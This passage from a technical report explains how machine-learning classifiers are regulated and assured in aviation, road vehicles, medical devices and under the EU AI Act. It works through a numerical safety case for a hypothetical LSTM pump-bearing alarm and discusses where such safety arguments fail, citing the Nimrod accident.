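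The general specifications are not yet in force. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on its first proposal. A second proposal, which will apply the general framework to fields such as aircraft design and air traffic control, had not yet appeared either. In its *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026), EASA scheduled the second proposal for the first quarter of 2026 and the decision on the general specifications for 2027. Two standards bodies, EUROCAE and SAE, have meanwhile been writing a detailed process standard, ED-324/ARP6983, which Werner and colleagues expected to appear in 2026.

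### Other industries

For road vehicles, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as a publicly available specification (PAS), which ranks below a full international standard. It supplements ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronic systems and, at its strictest level, limits dangerous random hardware failures to 10⁻⁸ per hour. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation, as when it misclassifies a signal in unfamiliar conditions. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for a safety argument supported by evidence about the data, the model and its behaviour in operation, much as EASA does.

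ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in January 2024, gives guidance on AI in functional safety generally, but as a technical report it contains no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first, existing standards combined with extra methods can cover the second, and no known set of methods is sufficient for the third. A small recurrent classifier with a well-defined task might qualify for the second class. ISO and IEC began a successor, the TS 22440 series, to turn this guidance into requirements.

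Regulators can approve classifiers in medical devices with modest numerical targets. In 1997, an American Heart Association task force recommended that automatic defibrillators detect more than 90% of cases of coarse ventricular fibrillation and correctly withhold a shock in more than 99% of normal heart rhythms. It asked for at least 200 recordings of coarse ventricular fibrillation and 100 of normal rhythms. A 10% miss rate is acceptable because patients would very probably die without the device, while an unnecessary shock is a new danger. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans, a manufacturer can make changes such as retraining without a new application if it has described the changes and their tests in advance and each new version passes those tests.

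The EU AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, applies across industries. The systems it classes as high-risk include safety components in the supply of electricity, gas or water, so a grid-stability classifier that triggers protection could be high-risk. The Act's requirements cover risk management, representative data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, but it sets no failure rate. In aviation, the Act works through the sector's own rules, and EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to it.

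The Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026 for listed uses such as electricity supply, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. It also drafted guidance on which systems count as high-risk, with comments open until 23 June 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU publishes draft guidance on high-risk AI classification under AI Act* (2026).

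### A safety argument for one alarm

A safety argument, or safety case, starts from a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. In 2021, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published a template for applying this to learned components, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*.

Take a hypothetical LSTM that stops a cooling pump when it detects a failing bearing. A separate trip stops the pump if vibration exceeds a fixed limit. The top claim is that a bearing fault goes undetected and wrecks the pump less than once in 10 million hours. The developer divides the target as follows:

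$$\underbrace{10^{-4}}_{\text{faults per hour}}\times\underbrace{10^{-2}}_{\text{missed by the trip}}\times\underbrace{10^{-1}}_{\text{of those, missed by the LSTM}}=10^{-7}\text{ per hour}.$$

The last factor is the probability that the LSTM misses a fault that the trip has already missed, so the calculation doesn't assume that the two fail independently. The developer therefore needs to test whether the LSTM detects faults that cause little vibration, and its average performance over all faults is irrelevant here.

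| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| At most one bearing fault per 10,000 hours | 40 faults in 600,000 pump hours | A new bearing supplier |
| The trip misses at most 1% of faults | 299 staged faults without a miss | Staged faults that vibrate more than natural ones |
| The LSTM misses at most 10% of the rest | 29 low-vibration faults on pumps held out of training, without a miss | A kind of fault that nobody staged |
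| The data cover the declared loads, speeds and sensors | Test plan with results for each combination | Operation outside the declared domain |
| Sensor errors within tolerance don't suppress the alarm | Formal proof where possible, otherwise a search for the worst error | Drift beyond the data sheet |
| Unfamiliar input leads to a safe stop | Closed-loop tests of the monitor and fallback | A pump that the plant can't do without |
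| The claims stay true in use | Log of every fault, miss and software change | Retraining without repeating the tests |

The numbers follow from the failure-free formula for demands. If the LSTM missed 10% of such faults, it would catch 29 in a row with probability $0.9^{29}=0.047$, just below 5%. The 40 recorded faults give a 95% upper limit of 0.87 × 10⁻⁴ per hour for the first claim.

The operator can use the same calculation to decide when to reopen the case. A hundred pumps run for about 877,000 hours a year, so the top claim allows an average of 0.09 wrecked pumps a year. If that claim is true, the chance of at least one pump being wrecked in the first year is about 8%, so a wrecked pump that year would suggest that the claim may be wrong. Misses by the trip give an earlier warning, because if the first two claims are true, the chance of three or more misses in a year is about 6%.

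Without the trip, the LSTM would have to miss no more than one fault in 1,000, and demonstrating this would take 3,000 failure-free tests instead of 29. The trip, which is the simpler component, therefore provides most of the safety in this design.

### Where such arguments are weak

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that caused the fire. Its preparers had assumed that the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and they treated the case as paperwork. The long record without such an accident had made them less inclined to look for hazards, although it could not show that the aircraft met the required failure rate.

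Leveson argues in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that the format encourages this. People asked to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and tend to overlook evidence that it is not. She would rather have analysts try to show that it is unsafe. The column of things that would undermine each claim is a partial remedy, but the developer fills it in and won't list faults they haven't thought of.

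Confidence also falls as claims are combined. If three claims each hold with 95% confidence, the guaranteed confidence that all three hold is only 85%. The pump case has seven claims, and several, such as the coverage of the data, are not quantified. The 10⁻⁷ figure at the top of the case is a product of three limits and several judgements, though a reader can easily mistake it for a measurement.

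For a learned classifier, the most doubtful judgement is that the test resembles real use. The 29 faults support the 10% limit only if they are a fair sample of the natural faults that the trip misses, but workshops usually machine a defect into a bearing instead of wearing one out over years. The developer cannot fix this by following the process more carefully. EASA's objectives require a developer to define the domain and show that the data represent it, but the dataset can still look complete if the developer leaves out a relevant variable. In the milling-machine recordings, a test plan based on speed and load would not have revealed that the recording day could be identified from air pressure.

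Safety cases are worth requiring because, without a written argument, reviewers could not see the judgements behind a safety claim. But a written argument is not enough reason to believe a particular claim. A reviewer who does not work for the developer should also choose some of the test faults and run them on a pump the developer has never seen.
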